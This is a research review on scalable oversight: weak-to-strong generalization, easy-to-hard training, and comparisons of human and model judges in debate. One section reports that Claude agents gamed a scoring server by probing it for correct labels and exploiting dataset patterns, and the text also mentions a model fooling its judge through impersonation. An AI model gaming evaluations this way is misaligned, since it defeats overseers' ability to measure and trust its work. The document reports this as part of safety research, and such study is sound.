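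The formula treats a confident correction and a confident mistake alike, so it works only if the student is usually right when it firmly disagrees with its supervisor. It also needs an estimate of how common each answer is. Burns and colleagues had balanced their datasets, so they set the threshold so that exactly half of each batch counted as correct. Related confidence losses did badly in their early tests when one answer was much more common than the other. An overseer looking for a few acts of sabotage among a million harmless actions would have a very unbalanced set and would not know what proportion was sabotage.

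### Answers the student has already read

The large improvement on the language tasks depends on what the student model had already learned. Part of the improvement came from human answers in the pretraining text, a problem that Burns and colleagues call pretraining leakage. They think it highly likely, for instance, that their models had been trained on questions like those in SciQ, a set of simple science questions. A superhuman model's most important abilities might not appear in the pretraining text, because no person has ever displayed them. The model might learn them through trial and error, and they could be harder to elicit.

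Other results suggest that some of these tasks require little elicitation. On many of the seven language tasks that Burns and colleagues examined, showing the largest models five solved examples worked about as well as training them on correct labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) removed the supervisor. Its method searches for logically consistent labels that the model can predict from one another, then trains the model on them. On TruthfulQA and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this matched training on the correct labels. If a model can do this well with no supervisor, a high PGR on such a task is poor evidence of how much a weak supervisor contributes.

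Burns and colleagues found that training a model on weak labels still made the correct answers easier to read from its internal activity, even where the model's own answers reflected its supervisor's errors. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read this activity, on correct labels. On a subset of the language tasks, the probes averaged 72% accuracy. When the model had first been trained on weak labels, the same kind of probe reached 78%, compared with 82% for a model trained fully on correct labels.

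To find out whether weak-to-strong generalization survives without leakage, Burns and colleagues turned to images. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The students were two DINO models, which learn from unlabelled pictures and had therefore never seen the name of a category. AlexNet labelled 40,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection for image classification. The researchers left the DINO models unchanged and trained a linear probe on top of each. They tested the results on another 10,000 photographs:

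| Student | AlexNet | Student trained on AlexNet's labels | Student trained on correct labels | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

Both students outperformed AlexNet, so a student can surpass its supervisor without having seen the correct answers. The better student gained 7.6 points of accuracy over AlexNet and the other gained 4.1, but the better student recovered a smaller share of its performance gap.

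The student's pretraining uses no human labels, but the task still relies on human concepts. People photographed these objects and can recognise them, and a model that learns which pictures look alike may group dogs together without labels. Nobody knows whether a superhuman model would separate safe research plans from unsafe ones as readily.

### What pretraining has to supply

If the labels mainly point to knowledge the student already has, weak-to-strong generalization should fail when that knowledge is missing. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using copies of two open models saved at different points in pretraining, 154 of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B. Smaller models from the same families, with about a billion parameters, labelled which of two responses was more helpful or more harmless. The researchers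 then used these labels to train a linear classifier on each copy.

Roughly the first 15 copies of Pythia did poorly and did not surpass the supervisor. Later copies improved and overtook it, after which accuracy levelled off and fluctuated. The point at which copies began to outperform the supervisor corresponded to how clearly their internal activity already separated good responses from bad ones. For Pythia on the harmlessness task, a probe's accuracy on a copy explained about 90% of the variation in the student's later performance, and was a better predictor than how well the copy predicted text.

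Yao and colleagues also built a mathematical model of the process. A correct concept is a direction in a space with very many dimensions, and the student is another direction that training gradually rotates. A student that starts at random is almost perpendicular to the truth, and they prove that, for a hard enough concept, it stays there even when it trains on correct labels. Pretraining gives it a better start. If the student begins close enough to the truth, each step tends to pull it closer in spite of the flawed labels, until the expected squared distance from the truth is at most about

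7δG/μ + 2φ²/μ²

Here μ is the strength of the pull towards the truth, and φ limits how far the supervisor's errors can push a step off course. The first term comes from random noise in training, where δ is the step size and G is the amount of noise. Smaller steps shrink this term but not the second, which falls to a quarter if φ is halved. The student can therefore surpass its supervisor, but the supervisor's errors still limit how much it can improve.

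In simulations, students with a good start quickly overtook the supervisor, then slowly fell back towards its level as training continued, much as Burns and colleagues had seen with language models. Students with a poor start never overtook the supervisor.

*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) reaches a compatible result for small two-layer neural networks. The student has learned features for many tasks in pretraining, and its supervisor has specialised in one of them. Awano and Suzuki prove that the student uses the supervisor's output to find the right features for that task and keeps its other abilities. They confirmed this only on synthetic data.

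These theories assume that pretraining has already supplied a good approximation of the concept. Yao and colleagues represent all of pretraining by a standard statistical procedure that finds the direction in which data vary most, and they acknowledge that this leaves out much of what large models learn. Their tests on language models also cover only helpfulness and harmlessness, and human writing contains plenty of guidance on both. The saved copies show what happens when a student knows too little, but not when it has knowledge that no human text contains.

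### Supervisors on unfamiliar ground

In the original design, the supervisor learns from the same kind of examples that it later labels. People overseeing a superhuman model may not have learned from examples like the ones they have to judge. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) compares them to a radiologist who is used to one type of scan and misreads images from a different machine.

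They repeated the image experiment with this complication. The supervisor had learned from ordinary ImageNet photographs but now had to label pictures that the experimenters had degraded in one of 19 ways. For 11 of the 19, the student ended up less accurate than its supervisor, which makes PGR negative. For example, if a supervisor scored 40%, its student 35% and the ceiling was 60%, PGR would be (35 − 40) / (60 − 40) = −0.25. The student had the same pretraining advantage as before, so strong prior knowledge was not enough to prevent this result when the supervisor labeled images unlike those it had learned from.

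Jeon and colleagues found that supervisors trained from different random starting points differed much more in accuracy on unfamiliar data than on familiar data. Their method, RAVEN, uses this variation. The student first trains on examples that all the supervisors label alike. Training then adjusts both the student and the weight given to each supervisor's labels. The most accurate supervisor usually ended up with the highest weight, although the student had no information about which one that was. On tasks with unfamiliar data, RAVEN beat the best alternative method by 55% for images, 57% for text classification and 33% for preferences between responses. RAVEN relies on some supervisors being more accurate than others on unfamiliar data. If they all mislabeled it in the same way, the student would learn their shared mistake in the first stage.

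### Correct labels for the easy cases

People make fewer mistakes on easy problems than on hard ones. A mathematician can mark school exercises without error but be lost in a proof outside their field. This suggests another way to build the gap, called easy-to-hard generalization. Experimenters train the strong model on correct labels for easy cases only, then test it on hard ones. The overseer in this design can't label the hard cases, but the labels it does give are correct, so the model has no errors to imitate.

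Burns and colleagues trained models on easy chess puzzles and tested them on harder ones, using difficulty ratings based on how often human players solve each puzzle. The training puzzles were rated below a cutoff of between 800 and 1,300, and puzzles rated above 2,000 counted as hard. The models improved on average, often on puzzles rated up to 1,500 or more. But on the hard puzzles they did about as well as models without this training, or slightly worse.

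On the language tasks, where GPT-4 had estimated the difficulty of each question, training on the easiest 30% worked very well. Burns and colleagues warn that these estimates may be unreliable. If the "easy" set contained some hard questions, generalizing from it to the harder ones was easier than it appeared.

Later studies disagree about how far this kind of training reaches, and Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, suspect that one reason is the use of human judgements of difficulty. Hase and colleagues had reported in 2024 that models trained on easy data did almost as well on hard questions as models trained on hard data. Kordi and colleagues instead measured what is difficult for models, using the results of thousands of language models on six datasets. They borrowed a formula from educational testing:

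P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

Here θ is a model's ability and β is a question's difficulty. A model has a 50% chance of answering correctly when θ equals β, and about a 73% chance when θ is one unit higher. The researchers estimated the values that best fit all the results. They then divided each dataset into ten levels of difficulty and trained models on one level at a time.

Training helped less as the gap in difficulty between training and test problems grew, and across wide gaps a trained model sometimes did worse than an untrained one. Human measures of difficulty corresponded only weakly to difficulty for the models. The number of steps in a solution, for example, had a correlation of 0.49 with difficulty for models on GSM8K, but −0.08 on a set of competition mathematics problems.

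For oversight, how hard a task is for people matters more than how hard it is for models, since people can label only what they find easy. Kordi and colleagues therefore did not test this case directly, but their results may explain why earlier studies looked so promising. Questions that people find easy probably include many that models find hard, so a model trained on them has already practised on hard cases. It is uncertain whether the same would be true of tasks beyond all human experts.

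Correct labels on easy cases can also leave it unclear what the model should learn. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested easy-to-hard training alongside methods that use no labels. In one test, a model had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a school mathematics problem, and the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one solution, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than ten points of accuracy. In another test, the model had to judge whether political statements were factually correct, but nearly every method sorted them by political leaning instead.

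Easy-to-hard training did better than label-free methods at detecting malicious computer commands. Each method's score was how often it ranked a safe sequence of commands above a malicious one, so guessing would score about 0.5. When at least 99% of the unlabelled examples were safe, no label-free method scored above 0.75. A probe trained only on statements about which of two numbers is larger scored 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B, but only 0.67 on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The methods also assigned about as much confidence to moral and political claims, which have no agreed answer, as to mathematical ones.

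Canavan and colleagues did not test weak-to-strong training, but they note that its confidence losses resemble some of the methods they tested. They recommend using datasets with these complications, because good results on clean, balanced datasets may hide failures that nobody would notice in use.

### Claude agents take up the problem

Success in weak-to-strong training is measured by a single number, which makes the problem suitable for automation. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave it to nine agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The supervisor was a Qwen chat model with 0.5 billion parameters, the student was a Qwen base model with 4 billion, and the main task was to predict which of two chat responses people preferred. Some test questions came from the same sources as the training data, and others came from new ones.

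To set a baseline, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents then worked a combined 800 hours over five days and reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000. Each agent had its own workspace and shared its findings and code with the others. They could submit predictions to a server as often as they liked and see the resulting PGR. The comparison favors the agents, because they could invent new methods and run far more experiments, while the two researchers adjusted known methods.

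Each agent began with a different vague suggestion, such as looking at the student's internal activity. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, agents without such suggestions soon settled on similar ideas but still reached almost three times the human score.

One of the agents' methods scored 0.78 by using the student's own judgements to revise the supervisor's labels. It first asks the untrained student which response is better, using several wordings and both orders of the responses. It then estimates how often the supervisor is wrong in different circumstances, such as when its confidence is low, and combines the two models' judgements by Bayes' rule. Suppose the student gives response A a 70% chance of being better, and the supervisor chooses B. If the supervisor is wrong 40% of the time in such cases, the chance that A is better is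 0.7 × 0.4 / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6), or about 61%, so the new label favours A. If the supervisor is wrong only 10% of the time, the chance falls to about 21%, and the label favours B. The student trains on the new labels, and the process repeats.

Like the confidence loss, this method lets the student overrule its supervisor, so it depends on the student's judgments being good before training. Another of the agents' methods scored 0.93. It looked for a direction in the student's internal activity that separates true from false, then rewarded the student for confident preferences that stayed the same when the two responses were swapped.

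### How the agents gamed the score

The researchers had removed the correct labels from the agents' workspaces and tried to rid the datasets of telltale patterns. The agents found ways around these precautions:

- On mathematics problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct. It told the student to choose that answer and ignored the supervisor.
- On programming problems, agents worked out which language model had written each solution and which models were most often right. They also ran the programs against tests to see whether they worked.
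- Some agents trained many versions of a student from different random starting points, kept the one with the best test score, and used it to train the next generation.
- Agents extracted correct labels from the scoring server. They changed a single prediction and submitted the whole set again. If PGR rose, the new label was right. They used this on the five examples about which they were least certain.

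Wen, Qiu and colleagues had not predicted any of this, and when they closed one loophole, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic reports that the researchers detected and disqualified the gamed entries.

Most of these tricks are easy to recognise as cheating once found. Keeping the version with the best test score is less clear-cut, because human researchers often do a milder form of it by accident. With unlimited submissions, the test set became part of the search for a good method, and some of the 0.97 may reflect luck on those questions. Testing on questions from new sources did not solve the problem, because in mathematics and programming, methods that relied on patterns in the data scored well on those too.

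### New tasks and a production model

Tests on tasks not used in the search are therefore better evidence. The researchers applied two of the agents' methods to mathematics and programming. They could adjust the settings for each task but not the methods. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, which was still about twice the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse than its supervisor on programming. This method relied heavily on the student's predictions before training, which were much worse for programs than for mathematics.

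The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and data on which chat responses people found helpful. Accuracy rose by 0.5 points, which is within the range of random variation. According to the full study, the tested method was the one based on Bayes' rule, which had scored 0.78. Anthropic's summary instead calls it the agents' most effective method, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* repeats this. The result does not show how the method that scored 0.97 would have done.

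Wen, Qiu and colleagues trace the failure to the student's initial preferences. On the production data, the untrained model hardly preferred one response over the other, so the method had almost nothing to correct the weak labels with. They suspect this was because they made the model choose A or B immediately, and that its preferences might have been clearer if it had reasoned first. This explanation is plausible, but a single unsuccessful trial can't confirm it.

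### What a score of 0.97 can mean

A PGR of 0.97 means that a small model learned to predict chat preferences almost as well from poor labels as it would have from correct ones. The model's accuracy may differ from 97%, because PGR measures performance against a ceiling set by the same model trained on correct labels. If those labels record human preferences, the ceiling also reflects any mistakes people made when comparing responses.

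The agents reached this score by repeatedly consulting the answer key, through the server, for 800 hours. Developers overseeing a superhuman model would have no such key. At most, they could find a method on tasks with known answers and apply it to tasks without them. Whether that works depends on whether the method transfers. The agents' methods transferred very well to mathematics, moderately or badly to programming, and not measurably to the production model. The researchers could tell these outcomes apart only because they had reference answers in each case. Without such answers, a developer whose method had made the student worse than its supervisor might see a confident model and assume the training had worked.

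Burns and colleagues suggest some signs of success that can be checked without an answer key, such as whether a student's answers are consistent with one another and whether it can disagree with its supervisor. But the agents' 0.93 method trains the student to be consistent, and the confidence loss trains it to disagree. Once a method optimises one of these signs, that sign is no longer independent evidence that the answers are true.

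Wen, Qiu and colleagues hope that a sufficiently general method would let developers train models to evaluate work that no formula can score, such as research plans. However, they could show that a method is general only by testing it on tasks with reference answers, and research plans may differ from those tasks in ways that matter. The researchers recommend searching with several datasets at once and then testing on entirely new ones. A stricter test would also fix every setting in advance and allow only one submission, so that the people or agents applying the method cannot learn from the answer key before they finish.

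## Whether weak models make the mistakes humans would make

In weak-to-strong training, a small language model replaces the people who would supervise a superhuman model. Small models also replace human judges in many debate experiments. Researchers use them largely to save time. An experiment with human overseers usually takes several weeks to set up, each question may take a person tens of minutes, and researchers often have to revise the method and start again. With a model as the overseer, they can try a new version within hours.

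### Artificial sandwiching

In artificial sandwiching, a model that can't do the task alone takes the place of the non-expert human. This gives experimenters more tasks to choose from, because almost every task is too hard for some model, and they can weaken a model further, for example by limiting how much text it can read at once.

A small model can stand in for the human only if it is capable enough to make a real attempt at the role, which may mean asking sensible questions or following an argument. The small model and the large one must also be in some conflict. If they are two sizes of the same helpful assistant, the small one does best by asking the large one for the answer and accepting it, which involves no oversight. Debate creates a conflict by assigning one side the wrong answer, but many other methods have no such built-in source of dishonesty.

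Finally, model overseers are meant for piloting methods that people will later use, so researchers have to repeat the promising results with human overseers. Using a model gives them no practice in recruiting and instructing people, and it doesn't reproduce the particular ways a model's aims might differ from a person's. In the weak-to-strong experiments described so far, no person supplied the weak labels.

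A small model is a good substitute for a human if its mistakes resemble human mistakes in the respects that affect the result. The strong model's ability to learn the mistakes matters most when the overseer labels training data, while the effect of arguments on the mistakes matters most when the overseer is a judge.

### A model that predicts its overseer

Suppose a reviewer approves every program that passes the tests supplied with it. A model trained on the reviewer's verdicts could learn to predict whether a program works or whether the reviewer would approve it. Both predictions match the verdicts when the reviewer is right, but only the second matches them when the reviewer is wrong, so training favours the second.

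A superhuman model trained on human judgements may learn to output what a human would say instead of its own best prediction. Such a model is called a human simulator. Christiano, Cotra and Xu raised this worry in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, and the summary here follows Burns and colleagues.

A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would have a PGR of 0. As EleutherAI points out, weak-to-strong generalization therefore depends on the student not fitting its labels too well. The labels are better evidence for the supervisor's rules of thumb than for the truth, but pretraining makes the student initially favor the truth over those rules. The student surpasses its supervisor if this initial preference outweighs the evidence from the labels.

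Burns and colleagues measured imitation by counting how often the student and the supervisor gave the same answer. If a supervisor is right 70% of the time and its student is always right, they agree on 70% of the questions. If they agree on more than 70%, the student must share some of the supervisor's mistakes. With ordinary training, agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. The confidence loss lowered agreement, mainly because students copied fewer mistakes.

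Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to learn them. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have trouble fitting the errors of smaller models because their pretraining didn't teach them to imitate those errors. But a model trained on human writing has had a lot of practice predicting what people write, so imitation may be a milder problem in these experiments than it would be with human supervisors.

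### Equal accuracy, different errors

The type of error affects what the student can learn. Suppose 30% of the labels are wrong. If the errors are random, about 70 of every 100 similar questions will have the right label, so the student can learn the correct answer for questions of that kind. If the errors all fall on one kind of question, every label of that kind may be wrong, and there is no way to tell from the labels.

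Burns and colleagues compared these cases using the science questions in SciQ. They trained simple classifiers on a medium-sized model's internal representation of each question. The supervisors could use only some of the features, while the student could use all of them. The student could therefore reproduce any supervisor's judgements, and it hardly improved on them.

The researchers then replaced the supervisors' errors with random ones, keeping the accuracy of the labels the same. The student became substantially more accurate than its labels. In a third version, they added random errors to one supervisor's labels. The student ended up about as accurate as the supervisor's original labels, so it had filtered out the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

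On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues started with correct labels and flipped enough of them to match a weak model's error rate. They chose which labels to flip in several ways:

- at random
- on the longest or the shortest questions
- on the questions about which the strong model was least confident
- on the questions that the strong model would have answered correctly with the most confidence

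Students' results varied widely even though the labels were always equally accurate. Students often kept improving throughout training when the errors were random, but when the errors came from a real weak model, they often improved at first and then began to copy them. Copying set in much faster when the errors fell on the longest questions, because that pattern is easy to learn.

In the most extreme test, the researchers made imitation trivial by adding the weak model's opinion to every prompt, in the form "I think this is incorrect. What do you think?" The student could match its training labels by repeating the opinion. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002. With the confidence loss, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.046, though the confidence loss still helped on several tasks.

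A superhuman model would not normally find its overseer's verdict in the question, but if it could predict the verdict reliably, it would be in nearly the same position as these students. With the confidence loss, average PGR was about 0.8 when imitation was hard and close to zero when it was trivial. The experiments don't show where human labels would fall between these extremes. Burns and colleagues propose testing this directly, for example by having third-graders (about eight years old) supervise today's strongest models.

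Human errors are probably more harmful than random ones. In the sandwiching experiments, people accepted false claims that sounded confident, and doing research made them more confident in wrong answers. A model trained on millions of human arguments could plausibly learn to predict both tendencies.

### Shortcuts that stop working

Some systematic errors arise because a labeller has learned a shortcut. A labeller who has mostly seen cows in pastures and camels in deserts may go by the background and mislabel a cow on sand. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies when a student can improve on a teacher that makes this kind of mistake.

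Their analysis uses a simplified statistical model in which the teacher and student learn by linear regression. If the student has plenty of labels and represents backgrounds in a way unrelated to the teacher's, its reduction in error compared with the teacher is proportional to

b + s · [(t − ℓ)² − (u − ℓ)²]

Here ℓ is the share of unusual cases, such as cows on sand, in the data the teacher learned from. Likewise, u is the share in the data the teacher labels for the student, and t is the share in the final test. The teacher uses b background features, and s measures how clearly those features separate usual cases from unusual ones.

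If u equals ℓ, the expression is always positive and the student does better than its teacher. But suppose unusual cases make up 40% of the teacher's training data, 10% of the cases it labels, and 50% of the test. The bracket is then 0.01 − 0.09 = −0.08. With two background features, the student does worse than its teacher whenever s is greater than 25, however many labels it receives.

Liu and colleagues found the same pattern with pretrained image models on four sets of photographs. When the teacher had learned from unbalanced data, the student gained less as the pictures to be labelled became more balanced, even though balanced data normally helps. Retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about, using a loss more tolerant of wrong labels, improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons.

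Human overseers could face a similar mismatch, like Jeon and colleagues' radiologist reading scans from an unfamiliar machine. An experimenter who wants a small model to represent human overseers must therefore consider which shortcuts people take and how often those shortcuts fail on the new material, as well as people's overall accuracy.

### Mistakes that models share

Liu and colleagues' analysis also predicts that a student will gain more if it represents the background differently from its teacher. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reports a related pattern in language models, using a measure of how many mistakes two models share.

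Their measure extends an older one called error consistency:

k = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

The observed value is the share of questions that both models get right or both get wrong. The expected value is what this share would be if their errors were independent. Two models with 90% accuracy would both be right or both be wrong on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions by chance. If the actual share is 91%, k is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Goel and colleagues also use the probabilities models assign to their answers, and they count two different wrong answers as a disagreement. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than expected from their accuracies.

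In the first experiment, nine models judged whether free-text answers from 39 models were correct, without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes were more like its own, even after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers to be correct, but only 67% of a larger Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

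In weak-to-strong training with 12 pairs of models, students gained more on tasks where their mistakes differed more from their supervisor's. When a supervisor has knowledge the student lacks, training can pass on that knowledge as well as draw out what the student already has. But Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. If researchers use increasingly capable models as overseers, these may increasingly miss the same errors as the models they supervise.

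This makes it harder to tell whether a model overseer gives results that are too good or too bad. Shi and colleagues found that people and models often err on different questions, so a human supervisor might correct mistakes that a small model shares with its student, which would make the small model too pessimistic a substitute. But a student can learn to predict a mistake that it would not make itself, and it can probably predict a person's mistakes better than a small model's, so the substitute could instead be too optimistic. These experiments don't show which effect is larger.

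### The same debates before people and models

When overseers act as judges, researchers can compare people and models more directly by showing them the same arguments. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) did this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, comparing the judgements of 507 human participants with more than 75,000 judgements by models.

The debates concerned ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). For each topic, the researchers wrote a true and a false general belief, along with ten pairs of more specific statements. For example, someone who thinks that supersonic aircraft never existed is likely to think that US policy in the 1970s concerned only exploratory research into them. The true statement in that pair is that the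 policy restricted an existing market.

Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one of the two specific statements in three turns of up to 100 words. Each human participant joined only one session, and in each condition about half began with the false general belief. Participants chose a statement before the debate and again afterwards. Their disadvantage was a lack of knowledge about the subject, since no text was hidden from them.

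Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Consultancy did not help (51.3% before, 48.8% after). In another condition, Carro and colleagues asked participants afterwards about a different statement on the same topic. Accuracy went from 50.6% to 58.4%, so the benefit may have carried over to related questions, but the result was not significantly better than guessing.

The researchers asked some model judges for their own opinion. They gave others a general belief, either true or false, in their instructions, so that these judges began with about as many wrong answers as the people did. Asterisks mark statistically significant changes.

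| Judge | Own opinion, before → after debate | Assigned belief, before → after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% → 57.6%* | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | 52.3% → 50.8% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.8% | 53.8% → 60.9%* |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% → 90.4%* | 51.5% → 52.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 50.3% → 60.1%* |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 52.5% → 53.8% |

They also tested three small open models. None improved significantly, and Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5% when it started with its own opinion.

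### Is the comparison fair?

The larger models had probably read about these developments in training, so most of their initial answers were right. GPT-5.2 started at about 85% and could gain at most 15 points, whereas the people could gain almost 59. Relative to its initial errors, GPT-5.2 improved more than the people did. Debate cut its error rate by more than a third, from 15.2% to 9.6%, and theirs by a little more than a quarter, from 58.7% to 42.4%.

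Assigned beliefs make the starting points more equal, and with them two of the five larger models improved significantly. The study's title is therefore more negative about model judges than its results, which the abstract describes as mixed. But an assigned belief may not work like a real one. The judge was instructed to answer from a given perspective and also to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that some of the results may reflect how models handled these conflicting instructions. A model that moves to the right answer may have stopped playing a role rather than been persuaded.

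A high starting point also doesn't explain why some judges got worse. Gemma-3-4B had plenty of room to improve but lost almost 25 points. Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that small models are too poor at evaluating arguments, and that Claude Sonnet 4 may be too close in ability to the debaters. Kenton and colleagues had found a similar pattern, in which debate helped only judges of intermediate ability.

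The human result has weaknesses too. The percentages imply that only about 90 people judged the main debates, so their final accuracy of 57.6% is uncertain by roughly ten points in either direction and may be no better than guessing. They also started ten points lower than the people in the consultancy condition. If some of them had made unlucky first guesses, guessing again would have raised their score without any help from the debate. The researchers wrote the statements, and no subject specialist checked them.

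Other studies suggest that model judges can benefit from debate. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, debate helped both people and GPT-4-Turbo judge answers that depended on a text they could not see. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps a judge more by supplying missing information than by correcting an existing belief. If so, a judge's prior knowledge may explain more of the difference in how much debate helps than whether the judge is a person or a model.

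### Panels of people and panels of copies

Carro and colleagues also combined the verdicts of several judges. When they reanalysed the human judgements as group votes, debate raised accuracy from 43.1% to 62.5%. When they gave more weight to confident judges, debate raised it from 45.8% to 65.3%. With panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy rose only from 50.5% to 53.8%, which could be due to chance, and panels of seven did no better.

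This comparison favours the people because the researchers assigned each panel of copies a majority belief that was true for only half of the panels, so a majority vote was bound to start near 50% accuracy. Still, it illustrates a problem with replacing a group of people with many runs of one model. A vote partly cancels out people's individual errors, but it can't cancel out an error that all the copies share.

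Discussion made the problem worse among copies of Claude Sonnet 4, because a judge in the minority often gave in to the majority. In panels of three, minority judges with the true belief abandoned it 25.8% of the time, while those with the false belief switched to the true one only 17.7% of the time. In panels of seven judges chosen at random from five different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The researchers also gave these judges different personal backgrounds, so the improvement can't be attributed to the mix of models alone. Discussion did not help groups of people, whose accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

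### Judges who already have an opinion

People often come to a question with a belief they care about, which is harder to reproduce in a model than ignorance. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose COVID-19, a subject on which many people hold strong views. They recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about it and 34 sceptics to judge 121 factual claims, such as whether home-made cloth masks block fewer airborne particles than surgical masks. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant and could cite reference material. The judges could ask questions, and each took part in several sessions.

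| Judges | Debate, before → after | Consultancy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream beliefs | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical beliefs | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups. It clearly beat consultancy among people with mainstream beliefs, but among sceptics the difference could be due to chance. The two groups began with similar accuracy, because people can't tell whether a specific claim is true just from holding a belief that agrees with the scientific consensus.

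Consultancy reduced accuracy most when a judge was right at first and the consultant argued for the wrong answer. Only 49.3% of these judgements were still right at the end, and 39.5% among people with mainstream beliefs. Judges also became too confident. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a judge's confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. The score was 0.335 after consultancy and 0.231 after debate. A judge who always reported 50% confidence would score 0.25, which is better than the judges did after consultancy.

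The researchers then tried to imitate their participants with model judges, giving each judge a persona that described a person's background and beliefs about COVID-19. After a debate, these judges were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 69.8% for model judges without a persona and 70.1% for people. Rahman and colleagues take this as a sign that model judges with personas could help supervise advanced AI.

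The judges with personas may well be useful as overseers, but their higher accuracy counts against using them as substitutes for people in experiments. A persona that reproduced the biases of the person it was based on should have had about that person's accuracy, and these judges were eight points better. The judges without a persona matched people's average accuracy almost exactly, but that doesn't mean they made the same mistakes. Two judges who are each right 70% of the time could be wrong about exactly the same claims or have no errors in common.

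Carro and colleagues used a similar method and got a different result. Their judges with assigned beliefs were about as accurate as humans and much less accurate than the larger models that gave their own opinions. Carro and colleagues suspect that assigned beliefs override a model's knowledge to different degrees in different experiments. If changing the instructions can make a simulated person more or less accurate than a real one, researchers need human data to check the simulation.

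### Which findings carry over to people

Findings about the structure of errors are the safest to carry over from small models to human raters, because they don't depend on who makes the errors. With enough data, a student can learn to ignore a labeller's random mistakes, but it may copy mistakes that follow a pattern it can learn. This should be true whether the labeller is a human or a small model. PGR values don't carry over in the same way, because they depend on which mistakes the labeller makes and how easily the student can predict them.

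Experiments with model judges can also show that training against a fallible judge leads a model to exploit the judge's weaknesses, but human judges are likely to have different weaknesses. In the DeepMind training experiment, the strong model fooled its judge with comments that impersonated the judge, which most people would probably notice. In the study by Wen and colleagues, consistent arguments misled people, as did programs that passed their few simple tests. A defence against impersonation may do nothing against such arguments and programs.

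In debate experiments, results from human and model judges agree best when the judge can't see a text that the debaters have read, but even then the size of the effect differs. Khan and colleagues found that debate's lead over consultancy was about twice as large with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge as with human judges. When nothing is hidden from the judge, a model judge's failure to benefit from debate is weak evidence that people would fail too, because people did benefit in the study by Carro and colleagues. Elasky and colleagues found large gains for some model judges on programs and puzzles, but no people judged those debates, so it would be equally risky to assume that people would share those gains.

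These objections matter less if a company plans to use a model as the overseer, because the judge's failures are then direct evidence about the real system.

When the model stands in for a person, researchers can test the substitution by giving people and the model the same sample of cases and comparing which ones each gets wrong, both before and after receiving help. Error consistency suits this purpose because it was designed to compare the mistakes of image classifiers with those of people. Wen and colleagues did a simpler check by comparing their automatic tests with programmers' verdicts. Researchers would need to repeat such a check during training, because a person and a model that agree about ordinary answers may disagree about answers that another model has learned to tailor to one of them.

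## Planted flaws

A long program or a summary of a long document has no answer key, and an expert could spend hours checking the work and still miss something. Experimenters can create a reference answer by adding a flaw themselves. If they break one line of a program, they can tell whether a reviewer caught it, even if they don't know what else is wrong with the program.

McAleese and colleagues had other reasons for planting bugs. Style affects how people choose between critiques of ordinary answers, and people may be unable to check an obscure claim or notice a serious problem that every critique missed. Many ordinary answers also contain no severe flaw. Contractors agreed more often about which of two critiques was better when they had a description of a planted bug.

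Planted flaws are better for measuring missed flaws than false alarms. If the planted bug is on line 90 and a reviewer objects to line 40, the reviewer may be mistaken or may have found a real bug that nobody planted. To count false alarms, experimenters also need work they know is sound.

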